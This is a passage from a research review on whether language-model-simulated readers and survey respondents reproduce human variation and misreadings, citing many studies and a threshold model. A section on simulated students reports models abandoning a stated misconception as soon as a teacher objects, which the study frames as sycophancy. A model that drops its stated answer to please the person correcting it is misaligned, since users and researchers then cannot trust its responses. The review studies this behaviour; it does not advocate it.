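Suchecki and Florès also estimated the typical answer for each profile from other people's responses. Real people's answers correlate with this typical answer at 0.44, Gemini's at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, so the simulated respondents are more typical of their profiles than the real people are. Their correlation with the particular person they stand for is only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. This is somewhat better than the correlation of about 0.19 expected between two strangers with the same profile, because the profile accounts for that share of the variance. It is much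 worse than the 0.44 reached by a simple statistical model that used the same 31 facts and other people's answers.

A model gives each profile a fairly fixed answer, which resembles the typical human answer in some ways but is often too high or too low. The models' average answer to a question differs from the human average by about half a standard deviation. Before Suchecki and Florès correct for this difference, Gemini's answers are slightly farther from the typical human answer than real people's are, and GPT-5-mini's are only slightly closer. After the correction, both models' answers are clearly closer on average than people's, though they are still farther away on questions about obedience and loyalty to leaders.

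Running the same prompt repeatedly recovers little of the missing variation. GPT-5-mini answered for 1,000 personas three times, with its usual randomness, and two runs gave the same answer 70.5% of the time. The variance between runs was 0.098, which is 12% of the variance among real people with the same profile. For a given persona, the model's probabilities were far more one-sided than those people's answers.

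Some of the variation in people's answers is noise, because people misclick, change their minds or answer carelessly. Suchecki and Florès calculate that noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical answer to explain why profiles predict GPT-5-mini's answers so much better than people's. That much noise is implausible, because when Park and colleagues' participants answered the same rating-scale questions two weeks apart, their two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.76, which suggests that noise makes up about a quarter of the variation.

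Simulated respondents' answers also vary along fewer independent dimensions than people's. The number of dimensions would be 15 if answers to the 15 questions were unrelated, and one if they all rose and fell together. Suchecki and Florès report 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. For *n* questions, their measure equals *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*²), where *r*² is the average squared correlation between two questions. Solving for *r* gives a typical correlation of about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. A simulated person's answer to one question therefore predicts their other answers much better than a real person's does, and unusual combinations of views are rarer.

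Political interest showed the greatest loss of variation. Among simulated respondents, 79.7% of Gemini's and 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33.2% of real people. One in five real people said they were not at all interested, compared with only one in a thousand simulated respondents.

### Some answers vary enough, or too much

Compression is common but not universal. Park and colleagues also ran the demographic simulation with GPT-4o, an older model, and found little compression. In the European study, Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions, and GPT-5-mini's on two. On whether children should learn obedience, the variation between profiles alone exceeded all the variation among real people by about 22% in both models. A persona prompt that includes how much someone values following rules nearly answers that question.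 The models' answers differed far more between rule-followers and everyone else than real people's answers do, and this exaggerated group difference produced the extra variation.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found the same exaggeration with demographic personas. They tested four models on questions about American attitudes and about values in 63 countries. Political leaning accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in simulated answers. The pattern appeared for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models were no better than the smallest.

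Their measure may overstate the problem a little. It is a share of each model's own variation, which rises when the total shrinks, even if the gap between groups stays the same. If half a standard deviation separates two groups of equal size, the gap accounts for about 6% of the variance. If the total variance halves, the same gap accounts for about 12%. But this effect could not turn 1.5% into 67%. Suchecki and Florès also find that profiles matter two to three times too much even when they measure everything against the human total.

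*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that simulated respondents varied less than people even when they had detailed personas. The paper tested "digital twins", simulations of particular people based on their answers to more than 500 questions. Its 19 new studies compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. The correlation between twins and their human counterparts averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for simulations given only demographics. On a measure of closeness where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, the demographic simulations 0.746, and random answers 0.629.

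The 500 answers therefore helped much less here than the interviews and surveys did in Park and colleagues' study. The two teams used different models and measures, but the difference in their questions probably matters too. Park and colleagues' simulations were given a person's views on many subjects and had to predict views on related ones. The twins had to respond to new situations, often far from anything the person had been asked about. Predicting how someone will read an unfamiliar label looks more like the twins' task.

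Two audits of Lithuanian survey data cover many more models. The first, *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), gave 37 models the profiles of 100 employees, drawn from 263 who had answered 68 questions about their work. Unlike the spread ratio, its measure was how much a single respondent's answers varied from one question to the next. The standard deviation was 1.19 for people and 0.79 for the simulations.

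They also calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between human and simulated answers to each question, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. It averaged about 0.10 for the model that came closest, and 0.004 when the real answers of the same 100 employees were compared with those of all 263. A simple classifier given one real and one simulated questionnaire could typically tell which was which 99% of the time.

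The best model's overall score was no better than that of a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that copies the frequencies and correlations in other people's answers and uses no language model. But the audit did not find exaggerated group differences. Switching a persona between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations on average, close to the 0.46 between the real groups. Changing the education level moved them by 0.33, less than the 0.44 between the real groups, though very few of the real employees had only a secondary education. Changing gender moved them by only 0.06. The lack of exaggeration may be partly because a job title only hints at how someone feels about work, whereas a stated love of rules nearly gives away the answer to a question about obedience.

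The follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), compared 47 models that write out their answers, including 11 newer ones. The newest release scored clearly lower than an earlier one in five of ten product lines and clearly higher in none. Better general ability has not made models better at simulating a varied group of people.

### Why the answers converge

The way developers train models may partly explain why simulated respondents vary less than people. A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, which is called post-training. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, makes a model's output less diverse. The most direct evidence on surveys comes from *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues,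 2026), which compared three base models with their post-trained versions on a US survey about economics. The base models were consistently better at answering as individual respondents, while the post-trained models were generally better at estimating directly how answers would be distributed across a population.

So a post-trained model may contain information about how varied people are, even if its answers don't reflect that variety when it simulates one person at a time. But this evidence comes from only three pairs of models, and post-training combines several methods, any of which could be responsible. Post-training alone also isn't enough to cause compression, since GPT-4o was post-trained and showed little.

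Suchecki and Florès's simulated respondents were also more engaged in politics, more worried about climate change and less keen on obedience than the real ones. A model might learn to give such answers if human raters prefer them. Suchecki and Florès do not claim that this is the cause, because they did not compare their models with base versions.

There is better evidence, from an experiment by Suchecki and Florès, that models rely too heavily on particular facts in the persona prompt. For each question, they withheld the three facts that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers, which removed about half of the variation between profiles. The result was similar whether they deleted the facts or marked them "not recorded", so the shorter prompt was not the reason. GPT-5-mini's answers also became more uniform overall, with the most common answer to each question rising from 45% of the total to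 55%. A short persona prompt may therefore produce a more uniform group of readers than a long one, even though it specifies less about them.

Suchecki and Florès estimate that the models' answers depended on about seven or eight facts, compared with six for people, but which facts matter and how much they matter differ. Where someone lives accounts for about a third of what the profile can predict about real people, but only 9% of what it can predict about GPT-5-mini. The model gives more weight to whatever sounds most like the question. When asked whether the government should reduce income differences, a single item about equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in its answers, compared with 14% in people's. The prompt always listed values last, just before the question, which may have increased their influence, and the experiment covered only one model.

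Some variation can also be lost when researchers turn a model's output into an answer. The second Lithuanian audit included 14 models that return a probability for every point on the scale. Suppose such a model gives each person a 70% chance of answering 4 and a 30% chance of answering 2. The expected answer is 3.4, so if researchers round it, everyone answers 3, which the model gives no chance of being chosen. The audit found that averaging the probabilities gave a distribution much closer to the human one than rounding did. Even so, most of the models that write out their answers reproduced the correlations between questions better. Drawing answers at random doesn't restore the variation either when the probabilities are too one-sided, as GPT-5-mini's repeated answers suggest.

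Nearly all of this evidence concerns opinions, values and self-descriptions, where no answer is wrong. The economic games come closest to having a right answer, since one choice earns the most money, and in those games more information about the person did not help at all.

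## Do simulated readers understand too well?

Questions about what a text says usually have a correct answer, so a simulation of its readers can fail by answering correctly more often than real readers do. Researchers first noticed this over-accuracy in a test that involved no reading. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) reran four classic experiments with OpenAI's models in place of people. One tested the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that when many people estimate a quantity, their estimates vary widely but the middle one is close to the truth. Each simulated participant had only a title and a surname, such as Ms. Olson, and estimated quantities such as the melting point of aluminum.

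With the newest models, including GPT-4, most of these participants gave exactly the right figure, 660 degrees centigrade. In the other three experiments, larger models had behaved more like people than smaller ones did, but here they behaved, if anything, less like people. Aher and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training developers use to make models more truthful, because earlier models did not show the effect. The prompts may also have contributed, since a surname gives no clue to how much a person knows. But a fuller description did not help when the researchers asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how far away the moon is. The child divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and correctly arrives at 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

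Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, put 14 psychology studies to a version of GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. In six of the studies, nearly every run gave the same answer to a key question, so the researchers could not analyze those studies. They called this the "correct answer" effect, although the questions concerned politics, moral dilemmas and personal choices, and had no correct answer. In one study, 99.6% of the answers to a question about political identity were conservative. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, 99.3% were liberal.

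This is an extreme case of variance compression, and it shows that simulated readers can all give the same answer even when the model has no basis for it. If they did so on a question about a text, either none or all of them would misread it, depending on which answer the model favored. To find out which is more common, researchers have to compare models with real readers on questions that have a right answer.

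### Norwegian pupils and their simulations

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, studied 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11, who chose from 156 texts and answered questions about the ones they read. One question was what color of underwear to wear in Brazil on New Year's Eve to wish for love. The 750 questions were multiple-choice, true-or-false, or lists on which pupils had to tick every correct box and no others.

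The researchers split the pupils by class into two halves. They used one half as the target for the simulation and compared it with the other to see how much two groups of real children differ. Each simulated pupil answered the same questions as one of the 1,198 real pupils in the target half, about 30 questions on average. The researchers gave the model the text and a question, and told it to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old Norwegian would, adding that the student "may not always answer correctly".

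| Readers | Average score | Divergence from pupils' scores | Correlation with pupils on question difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, target half | 0.687 | – | – |
| Pupils, other half | 0.661 | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 0.378 | 0.518 | 0.41 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.956 | 0.634 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.958 | 0.646 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.966 | 0.679 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.972 | 0.713 | 0.29 |
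| GPT-5.4 | 0.974 | 0.732 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.985 | 0.773 | 0.25 |

Real pupils missed about nine questions in 30. Pupils simulated by Mixtral missed slightly more than one in 30, and those simulated by Gemini 3.7 Flash missed about one in 65. The simulated pupils therefore made between a seventh and a twentieth as many errors as real pupils. Translating the whole prompt into Norwegian lowered the scores of the two retested models by only 0.3 percentage points.

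The third column is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the pupils' scores and the simulated ones, which depends on how much the two sets of scores overlap. By this measure, random guessing resembled the pupils more closely than any model did. Guessers' scores varied widely, and some fell in the same range as weaker pupils' scores, whereas the models' scores were concentrated near 100%, where there were few pupils. This does not show that guessers are better simulated readers, since the models' averages were slightly closer to the pupils' average, at 27 to 30 points too high compared with 31 points too low for guessers.

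Guessing was also better than the models at predicting which questions pupils found hard, probably because of the questions' format. A guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right but rarely ticks exactly the right set of boxes, and the checkbox questions were also the hardest for pupils. The models did worse than this crude signal, which suggests that their few errors had little to do with what confuses children.

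The experiment exaggerates the lack of variety because every simulated pupil had the same persona prompt, while the real pupils came from three grades and differed in reading skill. Different prompts might have spread the scores out. But the shared prompt described a child in the middle of the age range, so it does not explain why the simulated pupils' average score was so high.

Many deception cases depend on what readers infer. Most of the Norwegian questions asked pupils to find information in one place, but 82 required them to connect different parts of the text or reflect on it. Balog and Bakken report results by question type for two models. The average score was too high by about the same amount on both types, 28 points for finding information and 29 for the 82 harder questions. The divergence was much smaller on the harder questions, about 0.28 compared with 0.64 to 0.70. This may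 not mean that the models simulated inference better. An average pupil answered only about three of these questions, so many real pupils probably got all of them right too.

### Why more capable models did worse

Across all six models, the higher a model's average score, the more it diverged from the pupils. In both families where the researchers compared a cheaper model with a stronger one, the stronger model was less like the pupils. If the persona prompt does little to limit a model's ability, the errors are mostly ones the model would make without the prompt, and a better model makes fewer of them. Newer models are unlikely to resemble the pupils more closely with the same prompt.

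The problem may come partly from asking for a *typical* pupil. On true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, pupils' success rate was most often between 70% and 80%, so a typical pupil would get such a question right. A model that followed the instruction literally would always answer it correctly and leave out the 20% to 30% of pupils who did not.

But this cannot be the whole explanation. Pupils' success rate on checkbox questions was most often around 20%, so a typical pupil gets them wrong. Checkbox questions made up about 6% of the question pool, and Gemini 3.7 Flash got only 1.5% of all its answers wrong. If they made up the same share of its answers, it must have got at least three quarters of them right, even if all its errors were on checkbox questions.

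An earlier study tried harder to make models think about students' limits. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 multiple-choice questions from the US national tests for grades 4, 8 and 12. They placed the models and the students on one scale with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. If a test-taker has ability *θ* and a question has difficulty *b*, the chance of a correct answer is

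P(correct) = e^(*θ* − *b*) / (1 + e^(*θ* − *b*))

Ability is measured in standard deviations above or below the average student, whose ability is 0. Suppose 60% of students answer a question correctly, which corresponds to a difficulty of about −0.4. A test-taker two standard deviations above average, at the 98th percentile, would answer it correctly 92% of the time, so replacing average students with such test-takers would cut the error rate from 40% to 8%.

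When they weren't instructed to act as a student, the strong general-purpose models did better than the average student in every grade. The researchers then tried three prompts that asked for an average student in a given grade. In the most elaborate one, the model first predicted whether such a student would probably answer correctly and, if not, picked the most plausible wrong answer. The prompts changed the scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average student across both subjects and all three grades. Some weaker models came close to the students' level in mathematics without being instructed to, apparently by accident.

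That elaborate prompt would undercount errors even if the model had perfect information about the students. When 60% of students answer a question correctly, the average student is likely to answer correctly, so the model should give the right answer every time and miss the 40% who err. Asking the model what share of students would get the question wrong would avoid this problem, but would no longer simulate individual readers.

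### Adults with charts and hospital papers

There is less evidence on adults. Panda (2026), in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, used a 53-question chart-reading test. A group of 191 adults recruited online had averaged about 65% on it. Panda wrote persona prompts for three skill levels and gave them to Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The least skilled persona rarely sees charts, sometimes confuses axis labels with values, and may choose an answer because part of the chart stands out. Panda defines this level as a score of at most 27 out of 53, or 51%.

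| Form of the chart | Low skill | Medium skill | High skill | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 75% | 73% | 75% | 69% |
| Description in words | 98% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The low-skill persona did as well as the high-skill one with images and marginally better with descriptions. With images, it also did better than the same model without a persona. Replacing the images with descriptions raised the scores by 22 to 28 points, so the model's errors with images were largely due to its trouble seeing them. With either persona, the model was much better than people at reading off a value and worse at finding clusters of points.

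The test used only charts and one model, so its result may not apply to prose. It still adds to the doubts about giving a simulated shopper the typed-out wording of a pasta box.

Hospital discharge summaries are closer to the texts that matter here, because patients act on them and many find them hard to follow. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 96 people's answers about summaries of varying length and difficulty with answers from an older version of GPT-4 that played people of different backgrounds. Participants could look back at the summary while answering. 30% of people rated a long, hard summary somewhat or extremely difficult. The simulated readers all rated it somewhat or extremely easy, as they did a long summary that the researchers had classed as easy.

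The simulated readers' answers to questions about the content agreed with those of people with a college degree 88% of the time, and with those of people without one 72% of the time. Ma, Zhu and colleagues suggest that confused readers are harder to model than readers who understand. If so, the method works least well for the patients who most need a clearer text. But the groups had only 49 and 47 people.

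The difficulty ratings are weak evidence of misreading. Someone can find a summary hard and still understand it correctly, and people misled by a slogan often don't find it difficult. For example, a shopper can read "Italy's #1 Brand of Pasta" with ease and wrongly conclude that the wheat is Italian.

The simulated readers were more confident than people on some questions, but not all. On three factual questions about medications and diagnosis, they never chose "I don't know", although some people did. When asked which activities or foods to avoid, people also chose "I don't know" more often, while the model tended to pick strenuous exercise. But on another question the model chose "I don't know" more often than people, who were more likely to give the more precise answer that the summary did not provide the information. The study is good evidence that this older model underestimated how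 hard a text felt to people, but weak evidence about anything else.

### Mistakes that do not last

A simulated reader might at first misread a text as a real reader would, then abandon the misreading. This matters for surveys because a later question can hint that an earlier answer was wrong. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested how firmly simulated students hold a misconception, which is a systematic error in reasoning, such as adding fractions by adding the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately.

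Do and colleagues gave seven models a mathematics problem and a student's wrong answer, and asked them to respond to a teacher as that student. The teacher either addressed the student's actual misconception, addressed a different one, or said only that the answer was wrong. A student with a real misconception should benefit mostly from the feedback that addresses it. To measure this, they took the share of simulated students who switched to the correct answer after relevant feedback and subtracted the average share who switched after the other two kinds. A result near zero means the content of the feedback made no difference.

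On one set of arithmetic problems, the shares for the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, were 96% after relevant feedback, 94% after irrelevant feedback and 93% after a bare "wrong". Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was only slightly more selective, with 73%, 68% and 59%. The better a model was at solving the problem without help, the less the content of the feedback mattered. In a further test, the models first explained the reasoning behind the wrong answer. Several of the stronger models gave a coherent explanation that fitted the misconception, but abandoned it as soon as the teacher objected.

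Do and colleagues conclude that the models treat any objection as a cue to solve the problem again with their own knowledge. The experiment has two weaknesses. The prompt gave the models only the wrong answer, so they had to infer the misconception behind it. The experiment also did not include real students, who sometimes correct themselves too when they learn that an answer is wrong. In the privacy-policy study, parents who got a second try corrected about half of their errors. That was a different task, but it suggests that some switching is normal and that a rate above 90% is too high.

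Models are much better at simulating a misunderstanding when they are told what the misconception is. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) asked 13 models to predict what short Python programs would do, answering as a beginner with one of 30 known misconceptions would. Claude Opus 5 chose the answer that fitted the misconception 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 95%. All six Anthropic and OpenAI models did so at least 85% of the time. Several smaller models and models specialized in programming did much worse. Qwen3-coder, for instance, gave the correct answer instead 53% of the time. In its written reasoning, it started from the misconception but switched partway through to solving the problem correctly.

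So the strongest models can make mistakes when told to. The test made this fairly easy, because every question listed the possible answers, and half were true-or-false questions whose only wrong answer fitted the misconception. More importantly, the researchers had supplied the misconception. In a survey about the pasta box, a researcher could tell 200 of 1,000 simulated shoppers to believe that an Italian brand uses Italian wheat, and about 200 would probably answer accordingly. But the result would only repeat the researcher's assumption about how common the belief is.

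Models' unprompted errors are a poor substitute for human misreadings. Yeltekin and Bauer cite work by Naiming Liu and colleagues, who found that models' errors on mathematics problems do not match students' errors. The weak correlations in the Norwegian study fit this finding. So a model that gets 15% of questions wrong may still miss most of the misreadings that 15% of people share.

### What a model has read and what it knows

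A simulated reader usually has the whole text in its prompt, so to stand in for someone who skims, it has to answer as if it hadn't seen some of that text. Zhang (2026) tested whether models can do this in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*. The curse of knowledge is people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less.

In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish where they have hidden an object. A character who speaks no Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks the character what they said. The model playing the character can read the Spanish in its prompt, which also lists the languages the character knows. Each scene has a twin with a different object and hiding place. Zhang counted how often replies mentioned the secret from their own scene and subtracted how often they mentioned the twin's secret, which could only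 happen by guessing.

Across 11 open-weight models, this net rate was 67 percentage points for speech the character could not understand and 72 for speech the character could not hear. Misunderstanding the situation was not the main cause. Most of the models could correctly identify what the character had perceived, and in the foreign-language scenes where they did, they still used speech the character could not understand, at a net rate of 68 points.

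Five of six proprietary models rarely did this. In the main conditions, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at or below 9. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 26 points when the prompt only listed the character's languages, but a setting that made it reason for longer lowered this to 3. So most of these models can now set aside what is in front of them, though they can fail when the prompt changes. When Zhang changed the prompt's layout, the character description and the wording of the question together, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points for unheard speech, and Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13.

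These scenes also specified exactly what the character had missed. Given only a persona prompt for a shopper in a hurry, the model would have to work out that such a person probably skips the side panel, decide which words they did notice, and answer without the rest. The simplest workaround is to leave out the text that the reader would not see, which stopped the leak in Zhang's scenes. In the Norwegian study, limiting the simulation to a few facts from each text brought its scores much closer to the pupils' scores, which suggests that full access to the text was a large part of the problem there too.

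However, withholding words from a model does not remove what it learned in training. The simulated participants who correctly gave the melting point of aluminum had been given no text to read. A model may also have learned that much American pasta is made in American factories, or that "#1 brand" is a claim about sales. A shopper who does not know these things may misread the front of the box even after looking at every word on it.

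Panda suggests that models may also have seen too few examples of real confusion. People who cannot read a bar chart rarely write about it, because describing the difficulty requires some of the understanding they lack. Something similar probably applies to misleading labels, since people who are misled do not know it. Those who find out may complain in a review or a lawsuit, but they describe the mistake already knowing the correct answer.

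Aher and colleagues suspected that training for truthfulness causes over-accuracy, which is plausible but has not been tested directly. Balog and Bakken used only models that had been through post-training. Isolating the effect of post-training would require giving the same reading questions to a base model and its post-trained version. Such a test could show that over-accuracy is partly a result of making models useful in other ways, since a model that readily repeats false claims is a poor assistant but may be a better simulated reader.

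### From school tests to advertisements

Children's error rates do not directly apply to adults. The Norwegian pupils were still learning to read, and some of their mistakes would disappear with age. The law would also discount those mistakes unless the text was aimed at children. Adults make many errors on hard material, as the chart test and Google's trial of simplified texts showed, but a pasta slogan is much easier than the material in either.

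School test scores also don't distinguish misreadings from guesses. Balog and Bakken scored each answer only as right or wrong, and didn't compare which wrong answers pupils and models chose. Many of the pupils' errors may have been guesses. Random guessing scored 0.378 on these questions, so correcting for guessing gives (0.687 − 0.378) / (1 − 0.378), or about 50%, as the share of answers that pupils knew. This correction assumes that every error was a guess, which is unlikely. But if many were, a simulation could miss most of the pupils' errors while missing far fewer actual misreadings.

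The largest difference between a school reading test and an advertisement is the purpose of the text. A school text contains the answer, and its author wants readers to find it, so reading skill leads them to the correct answer. An advertisement's wording may lead a careful reader toward a false one. Shoppers have to pick up on what "Italy's #1 Brand of Pasta" suggests to infer that the ingredients are Italian, and language models are good at picking up on such suggestions. A model that scores very well on a reading test might make the same inference, or it might notice that this isn't stated on the box.

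Simulated readers are therefore most likely to be too accurate where people go wrong because they skip the fine print, forget what they read or lack background knowledge. Where the wording itself suggests the false claim, a skilled reader may be as likely as a poor one to accept it, and a high score on a school test does not show whether a simulated reader will accept it.

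## When does lost variation make a minority of misreaders disappear?

Suppose 15% of reasonable readers misread a text, about the share in the Firestone case. Whether a simulation reproduces this minority depends on how much the simulated readers differ and how accurate they are on average. A threshold model combines both factors. The misreading rates it gives below, like those in the invented examples, are illustrations and not measurements of how a language model reads a text.

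### A bell curve and a threshold

In a simple model, each reader has a tendency to misread the text, which is higher for people who, say, are rushed or know little about the product. This tendency follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a reader misreads the text when their tendency exceeds a fixed threshold. If 15% of people misread the text, the threshold is 1.036 standard deviations above the average tendency, because 15% of a normal distribution lies above that point.

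Simulated readers face the same threshold but have a different bell curve. Its width is the human width multiplied by the spread ratio *s*. If simulated readers are more accurate than people, its center also lies *d* human standard deviations further from the threshold. With the threshold at *t*, the simulated misreading rate is

1 − Φ((*t* + *d*) / *s*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

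Claude Opus 5.5 had a spread ratio of 0.87 on opinion questions when given people's interviews and survey answers. At that ratio and with no shift, the threshold is 1.036 / 0.87 = 1.19 simulated standard deviations above the average, so 11.7% of simulated readers misread the text. With demographics alone the ratio was 0.70, which lowers the share who misread it to 6.9%. If the simulated readers are also more accurate by half a human standard deviation, the share at a ratio of 0.70 falls to 1.4%.

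| True rate | Spread ratio 0.87 | Spread ratio 0.70 | 0.70 and half a standard deviation more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| 15% | 11.7% | 6.9% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 11.5% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 23.8% |
| 60% | 61.5% | 64.1% | 36.2% |

*Illustrative rates from the threshold model.*

Losing 30% of the spread removes more than half of a 15% minority, because fewer people are then far enough from the average to cross the threshold. The shift toward accuracy alone would remove slightly more, lowering the minority from 15% to 6.2% with the full human spread. Together, the two effects remove nine in ten misreaders.

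A developer who holds back any text that more than 10% of simulated readers misread would therefore apply a much looser rule than intended. At a spread ratio of 0.70, a simulated rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 18.5%, or almost 35% with the shift as well.

These numbers depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong. Nobody observes a tendency to misread, so nobody knows that it follows a bell curve, or that its spread shrinks as much as the spread of opinions does. The model also leaves out guessing, and it assumes that misleading wording affects simulated readers as strongly as it affects people, because it uses the same threshold for both.

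The spread ratio may be lower than 0.70. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a median ratio of 0.49 for one model on outcomes from social-science studies held out for testing. At that ratio, a 15% minority would shrink to 1.7%. For 28 of those outcomes, every simulated answer was the same. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) measured ability in college algebra and found a standard deviation of 0.98 for students and between 0.29 and 0.58 for answers generated by six language models. The highest of those gives a ratio of 0.59, which would shrink a 15% minority to 4%.

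### When compression overstates the error

If 60% of people misread a text, the threshold lies below the average reader. Compression then puts more readers above it, and at a spread ratio of 0.70 the simulated rate rises to about 64%. Without a shift, compression overstates any misreading that more than half of readers share and understates any that fewer than half share, which includes every minority misreading.

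With a ratio of 0.70 and a shift of half a standard deviation toward accuracy, the simulation understates every true misreading rate up to about 95%. At a true rate of 15%, a shift of only 0.31 standard deviations in the opposite direction cancels the compression.

In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) found a large shift of that opposite kind. Four language models filled in a depression questionnaire as patients from 120 demographic groups. Of these simulated patients, 18.2% scored high enough for treatment, compared with 7.5% of US adults. Part of the excess came from the choice of patients, half of whom were transgender. But those who were not transgender also scored too high, by roughly one standard deviation in most groups. None of the 14,400 draws produced a severe case. The simulation therefore overstated the share of people who score high enough for treatment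 but missed severe cases entirely, as the threshold model would predict for a bell curve that is too narrow and centered too high.

When there are more than two possible answers, simulation can inflate the share of the most popular one even if most people reject it. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) simulated Turkish survey respondents one at a time and predicted their votes in a past national election. The largest party had won 42.6% of the vote, but 88% of the simulated voters chose it. Özkan suggests this happened because the survey did not record what separated supporters of two very different parties, so their personas looked alike. A misreading shared by 40% of people could grow in the same way if the others split between several readings. But for most texts the most popular reading is the correct one, and Özkan also found that simulated people's answers clustered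 most on questions with a single sensible answer.

### A test on digital skills

*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) provides an unusually good check on the threshold model, although it does not study reading. A national survey asked 6,245 Korean adults how well they could do seven tasks on a computer and seven on a mobile device without help. Song and Hong put the same questions to the model gpt-oss-120b, which answered as 1,300 people with a matching mix of ages, education, regions and sexes.

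On the computer questions, the simulated people rated themselves on average 0.61 human standard deviations more skilled than the human respondents did, with a spread ratio of 0.62. On the mobile questions, the shift was 0.30 and the ratio was 0.73. The shift of half a standard deviation in the table above is therefore at least realistic for a question about ability.

The minority here is people who chose the lowest answer, "not at all", for all seven tasks. They made up 14.2% of real people on the computer questions and 6.5% on the mobile ones. With these shifts and ratios, the threshold model predicts that about 0.3% and 0.7% of simulated people would do the same, or roughly four and nine out of 1,300, but none did.

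Song and Hong ran a more careful version of this comparison. They generated artificial answers from a normal distribution with the same average and spread as the simulated people's answers. The lowest category received 1.8% of the artificial computer answers and 3.9% of the mobile ones, compared with 0.2% and 0.3% of the language model's answers and 21.5% and 13.7% of real people's. The normal distribution therefore underestimated how many of the lowest answers the model would lose. On the mobile questions, the middle half of the simulated people was 97% as spread out as the middle half of real people, so nearly all the missing variation was at the extremes, which can't be seen from a spread ratio of 0.73.

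Some of this loss may be specific to rating scales. When the researchers told the model that a person had not been online for a month, it still gave the second-lowest answer to three quarters of the computer questions, whereas real people in that position mostly gave the lowest. The model seems to avoid the lowest answer, "not at all", and a yes-or-no question about a pasta box has no such extreme option.

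### Yes-or-no answers have no separate spread

On an opinion scale, the average and the spread can vary independently. On a yes-or-no question they cannot, because the misreading rate *p* fixes the variance at *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.1275 for a rate of 15%. What can differ is where the variance comes from:

*p*(1 − *p*) = Var(*p*ᵢ) + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the chance that reader *i* misreads the text. The first term is variation between readers, and the second is each reader's own unpredictability. Three invented populations all have a misreading rate of 15%:

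| Readers | Variance between readers | Variance within readers | Same answer when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% always misread, the rest never do | 0.1275 | 0 | 100% |
| 20% misread 55% of the time, the rest 5% | 0.0400 | 0.0875 | 82.5% |
| Everyone misreads 15% of the time | 0 | 0.1275 | 74.5% |

*Illustrative figures.*

The readers in the last row are identical, so the simulation fails on any measure of variety between people, yet its misreading rate is exactly right. Low spread on opinion scales is therefore a reason to suspect that a simulation misses misreaders, but not proof. Finding out requires a comparison with real readers of the same text.

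For identical readers to produce a 15% misreading rate, though, the model must change its answer about a quarter of the time when given the same prompt again. Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, answering from people's interviews, repeated its answer to a survey question 96% of the time, compared with 80% for people. Identical readers who were 96% consistent on a yes-or-no question would misread it either about 2% or about 98% of the time. The older GPT-4o repeated its answer only 79% of the time, so chance alone could produce a larger minority. A consistent model can reach 15% only if about 15% of its personas reliably misread the text.

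The source of the variation also matters when a seller aims a text at a particular group. If every simulated reader has a 15% chance of misreading, then simulated readers in a hurry also have a 15% chance, even if the real figure for people in a hurry is 55%. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) argues that variety has to come from stable differences between simulated people, because real people mostly give the same answer when asked twice. A simulation needs such differences to estimate the misreading rate for a targeted audience, though not to estimate the overall rate.

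### When a whole group is missing

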